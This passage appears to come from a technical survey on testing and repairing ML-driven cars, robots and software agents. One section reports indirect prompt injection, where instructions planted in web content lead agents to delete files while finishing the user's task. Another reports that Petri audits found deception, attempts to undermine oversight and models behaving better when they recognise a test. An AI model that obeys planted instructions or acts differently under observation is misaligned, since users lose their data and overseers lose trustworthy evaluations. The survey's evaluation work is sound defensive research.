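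Only two of the five runs with a changed plan (40%) ended with a blocked exit. The third blocked exit came from run 10, in which the robot ignored the notice and accidentally dropped the crate as it passed the exit. A tester can notice this only by recording all the stages of each run, because the totals don't show it.

Both rates also count only whether the attacker's goal is achieved. If the notice confuses the robot into dropping the crate on a worker's foot, the attack counts as a failure, although the robot has injured someone. To search for violations of the specification, the tester should replace $G_a$ with "the run violates the specification" in the second formula.

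### Deviation without an attack

The crate in run 10 would have blocked the exit even without the notice. Closed-loop tests often have this problem, because small differences early in a run change everything that follows. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) dealt with it in tests of two NVIDIA driving models, Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5. Each model receives camera images and a short text, then writes an explanation of the situation and plans a path for the car. The researchers garbled the text without changing its meaning and did not alter the images.

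They first tested the models on 195 recorded scenes, where the model's path had no effect on the next image. They could try many garbled versions of the text for each scene. With Alpamayo1, they changed the meaning of the model's explanation in 84% of scenes and made the path substantially worse in 34%. Where the explanation had changed, the collision rate of the planned paths was 7.7%, slightly lower than with clean text. Where the path had become substantially worse, the rate was 15.6%, an increase of 5.8 percentage points. A changed explanation was therefore a poor sign of danger for this model. Alpamayo1.5 was harder to manipulate, but successful attacks on its explanations raised the collision rate more consistently.

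For the closed-loop test, Teymoorianfard and colleagues measured excess deviation. At each time step $t$, they compared the attacked run $o'_t$ and an undisturbed run $o^0_t$ with the same reference, which for the car's position was the recorded drive:

$$\Delta_t = D(o'_t, o^{ref}_t) - D(o^0_t, o^{ref}_t)$$

An attack succeeds if the average of $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold over some unbroken stretch of at least a minimum length. Suppose the threshold is one metre and the minimum length is two steps:

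| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed run, metres from the recorded drive | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Attacked run, metres from the recorded drive | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Excess deviation | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The excess averages 1.5 metres over the last two steps, so the attack counts as a success. Without the subtraction, the undisturbed run would also exceed the threshold, averaging 1.3 metres over the same steps, and the test would wrongly count it as a successful attack. Averaging over the whole run would give an excess of only 0.93 metres and miss the attack.

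Across 50 simulated drives, the attack on the car's path succeeded in 72% with Alpamayo1 and 48% with Alpamayo1.5. Success meant that the car deviated from the human driver's recorded path. A car can do this and still be safe, because that path was only one of many acceptable ones. Teymoorianfard and colleagues therefore counted collisions, departures from the road and wrong-lane driving separately, and found that successful attacks typically introduced new violations.

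Subtracting a single undisturbed run doesn't fully remove the effect of chance, because two undisturbed runs of the same scene can differ, and looking for the worst stretch makes the difference more likely to exceed the threshold. A tester can measure how often this happens by scoring a second undisturbed run as if it were an attack. If 10% of these mock attacks "succeed", a 72% success rate for real attacks is still impressive, but a 12% rate is very little evidence that the attacks work.

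### Disturbed actions and failed tasks

A robot's actions can change a lot without making its task fail. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) measures action changes and task failures separately for world-action models, which learn to predict both how a scene will develop and how the robot should move. The attack makes faint changes to the camera images, chosen to shift the robot's actions as far as possible. It gets no feedback while it runs on whether the task is failing.

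The researchers tested three models on two sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO and RoboTwin. The table gives the share of tasks that the robot completed:

| Model | LIBERO, no attack | LIBERO, attack | RoboTwin, no attack | RoboTwin, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs actions only | 96.5% | 43.1% | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Predicts the future and actions together | 98.1% | 61.5% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| Predicts the future first, then actions | 98.4% | 66.1% | 92.9% | 75.4% |

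With the same limit on image changes, the attack lowered the first model's score by 53 percentage points on the LIBERO tasks but only 8 on the RoboTwin tasks. Testing only on LIBERO would therefore have made the attack look much more dangerous than testing only on RoboTwin.

The size of the shift in a robot's actions was a weak guide to whether the robot failed its task. On a smaller set of RoboTwin tasks, Li and colleagues tried gentler versions of the attack, which also had to keep the model's predicted future close to its original prediction. The gentlest version shifted the actions 29% less than the original attack, but the robot's success rate stayed between 84% and 88% across the gentler versions, compared with 84% under the original. With 120 episodes per version, differences of this size could be due to chance. On LIBERO, however, failed episodes accumulated larger action shifts than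 successful ones, so action shift and failure are related.

Li and colleagues also added random noise of the same maximum size to the images. On LIBERO, this reduced the success rate of the second model from 98.1% to 71.0% and that of the third from 98.4% to 75.2%. The optimised attack lowered these rates by a further 9.5 and 9.1 percentage points. By these figures, random noise accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total drop in success rate, although Li and colleagues conclude that it is much weaker than a targeted attack. An engineer could reasonably start by making these models less sensitive to random noise.

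Part of the study counted induced failures, meaning failures in episodes that the robot completes without an attack. Suppose the robot completes 18 of 20 episodes without an attack. Under attack it fails 10, including the two it had already failed. The induced failure rate is 8 out of 18, or 44%, while the plain failure rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%.

Like the driving score in the CARLA tests, the success rate doesn't separate harmless failures from dangerous ones. A robot that never picks up a cup and one that knocks a pan of hot oil off the stove both count as having failed their tasks.

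### Checking what a software agent has done

A software agent reads web pages and documents and can run commands, so an attacker can plant instructions in a forum post and wait for an agent to read them. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The agent's written response does not reliably show whether the attack succeeded. The agent may call the instructions suspicious and still follow part of them, or report deleting a file when the command failed.

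Several benchmarks therefore inspect the environment after the run. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the development of these checks. AgentDojo (2024) gave agents simulated tools whose state changes with use. One function checks whether the user's task was completed, and another checks for a security violation. WASP (2025), a benchmark for web agents, distinguishes starting to follow the attacker's instructions from achieving the attacker's goal, much as P-ASR and E-ASR do for robots. RedTeamCUA (2026) connects web applications to a complete operating system on a virtual machine, so an instruction on a web page can lead to damage on that machine.

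Suppose a user asks an agent to install a program, and an attacker wants a particular file deleted. After the run, one check tests whether the program is installed, and another tests whether the file still exists. Neither check uses a language model, so the same final state always gets the same result, and persuasive text cannot influence it.

The check covers only the parts of the environment that its designer thought of. If the agent empties the file instead of deleting it, a test that the file exists still passes. A check of the final state can also miss temporary damage. If an agent makes a private folder public for a minute and then restores the old setting, the final state looks normal, although someone may have copied the contents. Checking the rule "the folder is always private" requires a record of the whole run, as do the "always" formulas for cars.

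### When the user's task also succeeds

Xiong and colleagues used 50 cases from RedTeamCUA to test three agents, with an automated attacker that learned from its failed attempts. It had up to ten attempts at each case. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent achieved the attacker's goal and also completed the user's task in the same run. For the agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 cases came out as follows:

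| | User's task completed | User's task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal achieved | 27 | 3 |
| Attacker's goal not achieved | 20 | 0 |

The attacker achieved its goal in 30 of the 50 cases (60%). In 27 of the 50 (54%), the agent also completed the user's task, an outcome called joint success. If the specification is that the agent must never delete the file, all 30 cases are violations, and the system-level attack success rate is 60%. The 54% excludes the three violations in which the user's task was not completed. Users are less likely to investigate when they get the result they expected, but joint success doesn't prove that the attack went unnoticed, because the agent may have warned the user.

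The analysis doesn't show whether the attack caused the user's task to fail in the other three cases, because it doesn't include runs without an injection. The agent might have failed these tasks anyway. If three failures fell at random among the 50 cases, all three would be among the 30 compromised ones about 21% of the time.

The choice of measure can change how attacks rank. Xiong and colleagues also tested their own versions of two earlier methods, MUZZLE and StepJack, on the same agent. Both achieved the attacker's goal in 20% of cases, but joint success, where the user's task also succeeds, was 14% for MUZZLE and 10% for StepJack. On Claude Opus 4.8, Xiong and colleagues' own method achieved the attacker's goal in 24% of cases. The user's task succeeded in all of those cases, so joint success was also 24%.

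None of these percentages is the chance that a single attempt works. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had the same independent chance of joint success, a 7.5% chance would produce success within ten attempts in 54% of cases, and the first success would come after about five attempts on average. In the experiment, it came after only 1.2. The cases must therefore differ greatly, with attempts succeeding almost immediately in some and failing all ten times in others. An average over all cases does little to help an engineer identify which tasks are risky.

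The fixed, hand-written injection from RedTeamCUA never succeeded against Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the attacker that learned from its failures reached a joint success rate of 28%. The comparison is uneven because the fixed text had one attempt and the learning attacker had up to ten, but it still shows that an engineer can conclude little when a known attack never succeeds.

### Searching against a written behaviour specification

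Some requirements concern how a language model answers rather than the state of a computer. Developers publish these in behaviour specifications written in ordinary prose. One example is that a model should be encouraging without raising false hopes. No formula can decide whether an answer complies, so researchers usually have another language model judge it.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that automates much of this work. A researcher describes in plain words what to investigate, such as whether a model deceives people to reach its goals. An auditor model then plays out a simulated situation with the model under test over several turns. A judge model scores the conversations on several safety-related dimensions and selects the most worrying ones for people to read. In a first trial with 111 descriptions and 14 models, Petri found cases of deception, attempts to undermine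 oversight, and help with misuse.

Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. However, a model may recognise the simulation as a test and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the situations more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) starts from the text of the specification, whereas Petri starts from a concern. It splits documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements. A language model proposes situations that would test each statement and turns them into prompts. A judge rates the answers from 1 to 5, and the ratings guide the next round of prompts, much as the robustness value guides a search in a driving simulator.

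The final test has 20 prompts per statement and a yes-or-no verdict on each answer. Ahmed and colleagues propose a minimum requirement they call three-way consistency, under which a developer's model should satisfy that developer's specification when the developer's own model is the judge. Anthropic's model met this requirement on 81.6% of prompts, OpenAI's on 75.9% and Google's on 64%.

These percentages do not measure how often the models misbehave in everyday use, because the researchers selected prompts with a range of good and bad ratings. They are also an uncertain basis for ranking the companies, because the three specifications make different demands and the search may have concentrated on the weaknesses of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers. The tested models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

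A third method is to look for situations where the specification itself gives no clear answer. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) took pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request asks for a paragraph promising a company's board a 50% saving, with no caveats, so that doing the task as asked conflicts with serving the business well.

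Twelve models answered each request, and a judge scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each of two values. The researchers measured disagreement by computing the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and taking the larger one. If six models score 5 and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. The idea is that models trained on a clear rule should give similar answers.

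The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. All five failed on 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed strongly. Some of these failures came from contradictions in the specification. For example, one rule required the models to assume good intentions and another required them to avoid giving dangerous information, so both a helpful answer and a refusal broke a rule. More training cannot remove such a failure, because the specification itself has to establish which rule takes priority.

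### How far to trust a model as judge

Zhang and colleagues had three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, check the same 5,000 answers. Claude flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Any two judges agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8% of the answers, or 72.3% on average. Much of that is chance. If the judges flagged answers at random at their average rate of 40%, two of them would still agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

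$$\kappa = \frac{0.723 - 0.520}{1 - 0.520} \approx 0.42$$

Random verdicts would give a kappa of 0 and perfect agreement a kappa of 1.

Although these figures only compare the judges with one another, they limit how well the judges can match people. With yes-or-no verdicts, the three pairwise rates imply that all three judges agreed on about 58% of the answers. On the other 42%, at least one judge must contradict a human reviewer, whatever the reviewer decides, so the judges' average agreement with that reviewer cannot exceed about 86%. It may be much lower, because all three can make the same mistake. Ahmed and colleagues cite research in which model and human judgements align well, particularly when choosing the better of two answers, but deciding whether a single answer breaks a written rule is a different task.

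How the judges' verdicts are combined can matter more than which model is tested. Zhang and colleagues found that, of the requests with the strongest disagreement, all five OpenAI models failed on 9.7% if two of the three judges had to flag an answer, and on 49.4% if one judge was enough.

Many disagreements come from the wording of the rules. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model outlined one using other topics. o3 rated the answer compliant because it contained nothing false. Claude flagged it because leaving out well-established theories conflicted with the rule on factual accuracy. People could disagree about this too, so human verdicts don't always provide a fixed standard.

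A judge can also apply a specification too literally. OpenAI's specification told models to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, which could save the person's life. Most models scored poorly on this rule, which made it look as if they ignored danger when their answers offered help.

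A directed search looks for bad scores, so it collects the judge's errors along with the real violations. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations contain a violation, and the judge is right 90% of the time on both good and bad conversations. It flags 18 real violations and 98 harmless conversations, so about 16% of its flags are correct. Reviewers can remove the false alarms by reading the flagged conversations, but to find the two missed violations they would also have to read a sample of those the judge passed.

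## Explaining the failures found and repairing the system

After a tester removes the false alarms, the remaining violations need an explanation. An engineer who knows only that the car crashed in 40 runs can't tell whether to retrain the detector, change the brakes or keep the car off certain roads.

### Counterexamples an engineer can read

In the emergency-brake experiment, the misread picture had the coordinates (0.5, 0.2, 0.2), which stand for a vehicle in the middle of the road, 40 metres away, in poor light. An engineer can imagine this scene because someone named each semantic parameter before the search began, and can then check whether the training data contains anything like it. A norm-ball attack on the same picture would return up to 1.8 million small changes to pixel values, none of which means anything to a person on its own.

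For the same reason, an explanation can use only quantities that someone chose to vary or record. If a search covers only position and brightness, its failures can't be traced to a wet road. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) slightly expanded the available quantities with error tables, which list each counterexample's sampled parameters along with labels that people attached to the rendered objects, such as a car's colour or "forest" for a background.

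A readable description of failures can still be wrong about their cause. Among 500 misread pictures, Dreossi and colleagues found 13 that combined a forest road, one white car seen from behind, and other cars facing the camera. They summarised this as "The model does not detect white cars driving away from us in forest roads". But these 13 pictures are only 2.6% of the failures, and the count doesn't show how often the network handled the same combination correctly.

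### From a table of runs to a cause

A more reliable way to diagnose failures is to tabulate the runs, group the failures, find the parameters that separate failures from successes, and then test the suspected cause with an experiment.

The table needs a row for every run, including those that passed, with the scene's parameters and the robustness value. Some failures may come from flaws in the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses three simulators to check for this, and treats a failure as valid only if it recurs in other simulators with equivalent capabilities. The check can also discard a real defect, for instance if only one of the three renders shadows realistically enough to make the detector fail.

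Two crashes can start from different speeds and distances and still be the same failure. *Dynasto* (2026) therefore groups failures by what happened during the run. It records the full run, marks events such as the test car braking or accelerating, and clusters runs with similar features. Grouping also makes failure totals more meaningful. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that counting failures without regard to their similarity biases an evaluation.

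To find out whether a condition $A$ separates failures from successes, the tester can compute its lift:

$$\text{lift}(A) = \frac{P(A \mid \text{failure})}{P(A)} = \frac{P(\text{failure} \mid A)}{P(\text{failure})}$$

Suppose 80 of 200 runs at dusk fail, and 120 of 1,800 runs in daylight. The failure rate at dusk is 40%, four times the overall rate of 10%, so dusk has a lift of 4. Daylight has a lift of only 0.67, even though more of the failures happened then. These figures are meaningful only if the sampler did not favour dangerous scenes. A search guided by robustness values might have tried mostly close obstacles at dusk, so a diagnosis should use random or Halton samples.

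Analysing the failures alone can mislead. Dreossi and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out, to their 500 counterexamples. The sideways position of the first car had a large weight in this direction (0.74), followed by brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44). When describing the method, they take a large weight as a sign that the network fails whatever the parameter's value. When discussing the result, they conclude the opposite, that the network is sensitive to these parameters. We can't tell which interpretation is right without the successful runs, because a wide spread of positions among the failures may just reflect a wide spread among all the pictures.

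Even a high lift is only a correlation, so the last step is to change the suspected cause while keeping everything else the same. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes ROCAS, a tool that automates this step by re-running a scenario with altered software and physical parameters.

### The aircraft-taxiing study

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used the VERIFAI toolkit to test and then redesign TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a hand-written controller steers based on these estimates.

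Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many test runs started up to 8 metres away from it, so Fremont and colleagues relaxed the rule for them to

$$F_{[0,10]}\, G\, (1.5 - |c| \ge 0)$$

where $c$ is the distance from the centreline in metres. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The researchers limited the starting positions and angles to those from which this was always possible, so no violation was unavoidable.

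The search varied the aircraft's position and orientation, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. In more than 4,000 randomly sampled runs, TaxiNet met the specification only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway. Plotting the robustness value against each parameter revealed three problems:

- TaxiNet performed badly in the early morning, when the light was dim.
- Between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, the aircraft veered off completely. Another runway crosses there and interrupts the markings.
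- On clear afternoons performance was erratic, although the pictures were bright. At 2 pm, TaxiNet did better under dark clouds than under a clear sky.

To explain the third problem, the researchers compared pictures from different times of day. Shortly after noon, the aircraft's shadow enters the picture and moves across it, and clouds make the shadow much fainter. The shadow was not one of the search's parameters, so the table showed only a puzzling combination of time and clouds. A person had to look at the pictures to find the likely cause.

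They tested the idea under a clear sky with a fixed starting position, varying only the time of day. They ran the simulations once with shadows and once with shadows switched off. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Since nothing else differed, this result is much stronger evidence than the plots.

A cause found in one test may not matter in another. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied a TaxiNet controller under a looser rule, that the aircraft must stay on the runway, and found that the aircraft's shadow made little difference. On one runway in the morning, the network instead mistook a marking at the side for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night, the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting point because the marking was too dark to see.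 No parameter described the marking here either, and the researchers found it by replaying the run and examining the pictures.

Fremont and colleagues also checked which part of TaxiNet was at fault. When they repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the specification every time. The network's errors were therefore necessary for these failures, though a more cautious controller might have tolerated some of those errors. The component at fault is not always this clear. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software, in which failures often involved several components even when the fix changed only one file.

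The researchers then trained new versions of the network on newly generated pictures, using as many as for the original. In a separate experiment, they took the version trained on random scenes and continued its training with 20% more pictures of different kinds:

| Training pictures | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| New random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
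| New scenes from Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| New scenes, mostly from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random scenes, then more random scenes | 85% | – |
| Random scenes, then scenes like those that had failed | 82% | – |
| Random scenes, then scenes at the crossing only | 73% | – |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. But most of the improvement, from 55% to 82%, came from training on random scenes chosen without using the diagnosis. These scenes came from the same Scenic program as the test scenes, so the network was training on the kind of scene it would be tested on. Using the diagnosis to show the network more of the crossing and the start of the runway raised the result to 86%, but worsened performance elsewhere on the runway. At the crossing, the aircraft now rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from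 the centreline.

The last row shows that the obvious repair can make a system worse. The researchers knew that TaxiNet failed at the crossing, so they gave it more pictures of the crossing, but its overall success rate fell by nine percentage points. They acknowledge that even the best version, which failed 14% of the time, is not good enough for a safety-critical system.

### Training on counterexamples

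Counterexample-guided data augmentation adds only pictures that the network gets wrong. Dreossi and colleagues tested it in 2018 on squeezeDet, a detector for self-driving cars, using 1,500 synthetic training pictures of roads. On ordinary test pictures, the detector had a precision of 98.5% (the share of its detections that were real cars) and a recall of 98.4% (the share of real cars it detected). The researchers then collected counterexamples, which they defined as pictures with a precision or recall below 75%, added 750 of them to the training data, and trained the detector again. For comparison, they also tried standard augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing pictures. The table gives the results on a separate set of counterexamples collected with four sampling methods:

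| Pictures added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred pictures | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Counterexamples from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples from Halton sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Counterexamples from the cross-entropy method | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| 250 pictures chosen with the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

Counterexamples clearly helped more than standard augmentation, and using the error table gave nearly the same improvement with a third of the pictures. The comparison doesn't include a detector trained on 750 new random pictures, chosen whether or not the original detector had misread them, so part of the gain may come simply from having new scenes, as happened with TaxiNet. The tests also covered only the detector, not a car that had to brake in response to it.

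The researchers repeated the cycle of searching and retraining. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall, but they could still find new failures. The best detector from the second cycle had a precision of only 53% on the counterexamples collected against it. Collecting counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first cycle, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They suggest that this increasing time is an informal measure of assurance. However, it reflects how hard it is to find failures by random sampling, and a better search might find them much sooner. On the original detector, sampling guided by the error table found 329 failures in 10,000 trials, while random sampling found 103.

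### The brake that still hit the cow

Seshia and colleagues tested whether retraining could prevent collisions in the simulated car that brakes for cows, whose neural network labels each camera picture "cow" or "not cow". They had 1,000 road pictures with and without cows, and the original network reached 95% accuracy. They added the misread test pictures to the training data and retrained the network. The new versions reached about 92% accuracy on the validation set, but the car still hit an obstacle placed in an adversarial position.

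The car hit the obstacle at a lower speed because the network detected the obstacle earlier. The difference can be large. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared hits an obstacle at 8.1 metres per second if it starts braking 10 metres away, and at 4.1 metres per second if it starts 13 metres away. A specification that only forbids collisions doesn't capture this improvement, so the tester should also record the impact speed.

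Validation accuracy weights every picture equally, but a collision depends on a few pictures taken as the car approaches the obstacle. The added pictures also came from the test set, not from the runs that ended in a crash, so the experiment leaves open whether training on those runs would have worked better.

Seshia and colleagues also tried to discourage confident mistakes by using a different loss. With two labels, their hinge loss is

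$$\ell = \max(0,\; k + \hat{y}_{wrong} - \hat{y}_{true})$$

where $\hat{y}_{wrong}$ and $\hat{y}_{true}$ are the network's confidence in the wrong and the true label. Suppose a picture shows a cow, and the network's confidence is 0.46 for "cow" and 0.54 for "not cow". With $k = 0$, the loss is 0.08. With $k = -0.1$, it is zero, because the network prefers the wrong label by less than 0.1. Training then has no reason to correct this error and concentrates on more confident ones. The results were:

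| $k$ | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| −0.25 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

As $k$ went from $0$ to $-0.1$, accuracy on counterexamples rose from 0.11 to 0.89, while accuracy on the original test set fell from 0.69 to 0.50. Seshia and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and call the result preliminary. It is weak evidence even for a trade-off, because a network that always answered "cow" would score about 0.50 on a test set in which half the pictures showed cows. It would also do very well on the counterexamples if most of them showed cows that the original network had missed.

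Two other details support this reading. The paper reports the log loss, which penalises low confidence in the true label, and every value lies between 0.68 and 0.70. A network that always gave both labels a confidence of 0.5 would score $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so none of these networks had learned to tell cows from empty roads with any confidence. All five accuracies are also within 0.01 of a multiple of one ninth, as they would be if there were only nine counterexamples, so the set may have been tiny.

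### Choosing a repair

Retraining can change a network's answer to any input, including the ones it used to get right. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, measured this side effect in 1,708 simulated driving scenarios. The original driving model collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. One repair retrained the whole model by reinforcement learning on scenarios in which it had driven unsafely. The other left the model as it was and trained a second network to correct its actions:

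$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the original model's action in state $s$, $\delta(s)$ is the correction, and $g(s)$ is a gate that is either 0 or 1. The gate opens when the original model would eventually get into trouble but the car can still return to a state that the model handles safely. It closes once the car has returned. The two repairs had very different effects:

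| | Safe among the 1,464 originally safe scenarios | Safe among the 244 originally unsafe scenarios | Safe in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,464 | 0 | 85.7% |
| Full retraining | 871 | 111 | 57.5% |
| Gated correction | 1,451 | 117 | 91.8% |

The two repairs fixed similar numbers of the original failures, 111 and 117 scenarios, but full retraining made 593 safe scenarios unsafe, while the gated correction did so in only 13. Replaying only the original failures would have missed this difference. Training only on unsafe scenarios makes this kind of forgetting more likely, and mixing in safe ones might have reduced it. *ADReFT* (2025), which also corrects driving decisions during a run, reports the share of previously successful scenarios that a repair breaks. Every evaluation of a repair should include this figure.

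Guan and Li prove that their correction keeps the car safe whenever recovery is possible. The proof assumes exact knowledge of which states are recoverable. In practice, neural networks estimate this, and 127 of the original failures remained. Their safety criterion covers only collisions and leaving the drivable area. In one example, the correction avoided a collision by speeding the car up as it approached a red light, so a tester would have to check separately that the repaired car still obeys traffic lights.

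**Changing the controller** is often the better repair when the failure comes from an explicit rule, such as Apollo's fixed margin of 0.4 metres around roadside boxes or the rule in Uber's software that discarded a pedestrian's history when her label changed. Engineers can inspect such a rule and predict what a change will do, which they can't do with a network's weights. *FixDrive* (2025) automates part of this work by having a language model that can also process images propose a change to Apollo's driving behaviour after a violation. The evaluation includes scenarios other than the one that failed.

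**A run-time monitor** leaves both the network and the controller alone and hands over to a fallback when it detects danger. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish monitors by what they check:

- Operating conditions: the system is outside the situations its designers approved. For TaxiNet, this could mean approaching a runway crossing.
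- Inputs: a picture differs too much from the training data, perhaps because it contains an unfamiliar shadow.
- Model behaviour: the network's internal values or outputs look abnormal, for example when the estimated position jumps by three metres between two pictures.

Chakraborty and colleagues built a monitor that, unlike these, directly measures whether the system is about to violate its specification. They computed the positions and conditions in which the taxiing aircraft would eventually leave the runway, and used the result to label camera images as safe or dangerous. A classifier trained on these labels triggers the fallback. It outperformed monitors based on the network's prediction error or uncertainty.

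They use conformal prediction to guarantee that the monitor catches a chosen share of dangerous pictures, say 95%, if those pictures resemble the ones used for calibration. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. A monitor that flagged every picture would meet it, but the aircraft would then always run on its fallback.

**Restricting the operating conditions** is the simplest repair when the system can check the condition reliably. Boeing could have ruled out using TaxiNet in the early morning, which requires only a clock. A rule against visible shadows would be harder to enforce, because another vision system would have to detect them. An aircraft taxiing the length of that runway can't avoid the crossing, so a pilot would need to take over there. Restrictions don't change the failure rate in the remaining conditions, and TaxiNet sometimes failed even at its best times of day.

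These repairs can be combined. Seshia and colleagues suggest adding a run-time safeguard to a retrained network, because retraining reduced the impact speed but did not prevent the crash. A restriction or a monitor can also protect the system while engineers work on a slower repair.

### Searching again after the repair

Each repair produces a different system, and Chakraborty and colleagues warn that it may fail in new ways. The tester should replay the old failures and a sample of the old successes, then run a new search on the repaired system. Counterexamples that went into the training data can't serve as test cases, because the network may have memorised them.

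The type of repair determines how much of the earlier analysis remains valid. The tester computes the region of uncertainty without using the real detector, so retraining the detector doesn't change the region, and the tester can search it again for new errors. A new controller or fallback changes how the system responds to errors, so the tester has to recompute the region.

A monitor or gate also adds a new source of failure, the moment of switching. In the red-light example, Guan and Li's gate opened three times in just over four seconds. When they suppressed either of the first two corrections, the car crashed. Without the third, the car's smallest distance from the other vehicle shrank from 0.53 to 0.45 metres. A new search should therefore vary when the other vehicle moves and add errors to the gate's estimates, since a correction half a second late may not prevent the collision.

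## Weighing cost, coverage and the risk that remains

Every repair calls for a new search, so a tester has to know how long a search takes and how much to trust one that finds nothing. The time depends mostly on how often the whole system has to run. Suppose one classifier query takes 10 milliseconds and one simulation of the car takes 60 seconds. A tester who looks for misread pictures with 1,000 queries, then simulates the 20 most worrying ones, finishes in about 20 minutes, of which the queries take only 10 seconds. Simulating 1,000 scenes instead would take about 17 hours.

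The 20-minute plan can only find failures that start with a component error. In the track tests by Fremont and colleagues, the car came too close to the pedestrian dummy in six runs. The researchers attributed four of these to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. A list of misread pictures would not have led a tester to those four. Part of the budget should therefore go to simulations chosen without regard to the classifier's errors.

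Neither figure includes the work of building the simulator and writing the specification, which a norm-ball attack doesn't require. To model one area of a test track in simulation, Fremont and colleagues drove around it and collected hundreds of gigabytes of lidar data, camera images and positions. They turned tens of thousands of images into surfaces for the model, then marked every lane, crosswalk and traffic sign. If such work takes 400 hours and a team uses the result to test 20 versions of its software, it adds 20 hours per version.

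### Mixing cheap and expensive simulations

A simpler simulator shortens each run. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving systems, each in a simple and a detailed simulator. The simple ones supply the true positions of objects instead of sensor data and use a rough model of the car's motion. Tests averaged about 15 to 80 seconds in the simple simulators and 28 to 320 seconds in the detailed ones.

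Their method first runs a sample of scenes in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict whether the two will agree on pass or fail. During the search, a scene goes to the simple simulator only if the predicted probability of agreement is above 80%. The table gives averages over six searches, counting only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed:

| Scenario and time limit | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
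|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses, 3 hours | 663 tests, 17 failures | 360 tests, 76 failures | 410 tests, 247 failures |
| Vehicle cuts in, 2.5 hours | 613 tests, 0 failures | 320 tests, 129 failures | 305 tests, 177 failures |
| Lane change on a highway, 6 hours | 273 tests, 6 failures | 70 tests, 16 failures | 118 tests, 44 failures |

The second row shows that tests which need little compute can miss failures. Six searches in the simple simulator ran more than 3,600 tests and found no confirmed failures, although the detailed simulator exposed many.

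In the second row, SimFusion found more failures with fewer tests, so its advantage can't be due only to using less compute per test. Most of its gain over the detailed simulator alone came from using both simulators, not from the learned choice between them, which Sorokin and colleagues credit. When they chose the simulator at random instead, SimFusion's lead was only 17% for one driving system and 22% for the other.

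The method also takes time to set up. Running the sample scenes in both simulators took 7.4 hours for the first driving system. Spread over six searches, this raised the average time per failure found in the pedestrian scenario from 44 to 62 seconds. With a single three-hour search, the average would have been about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds with the detailed simulator alone. The method saves time only if the team reuses the classifier, and a repair to the driving system may change where the simulators agree.

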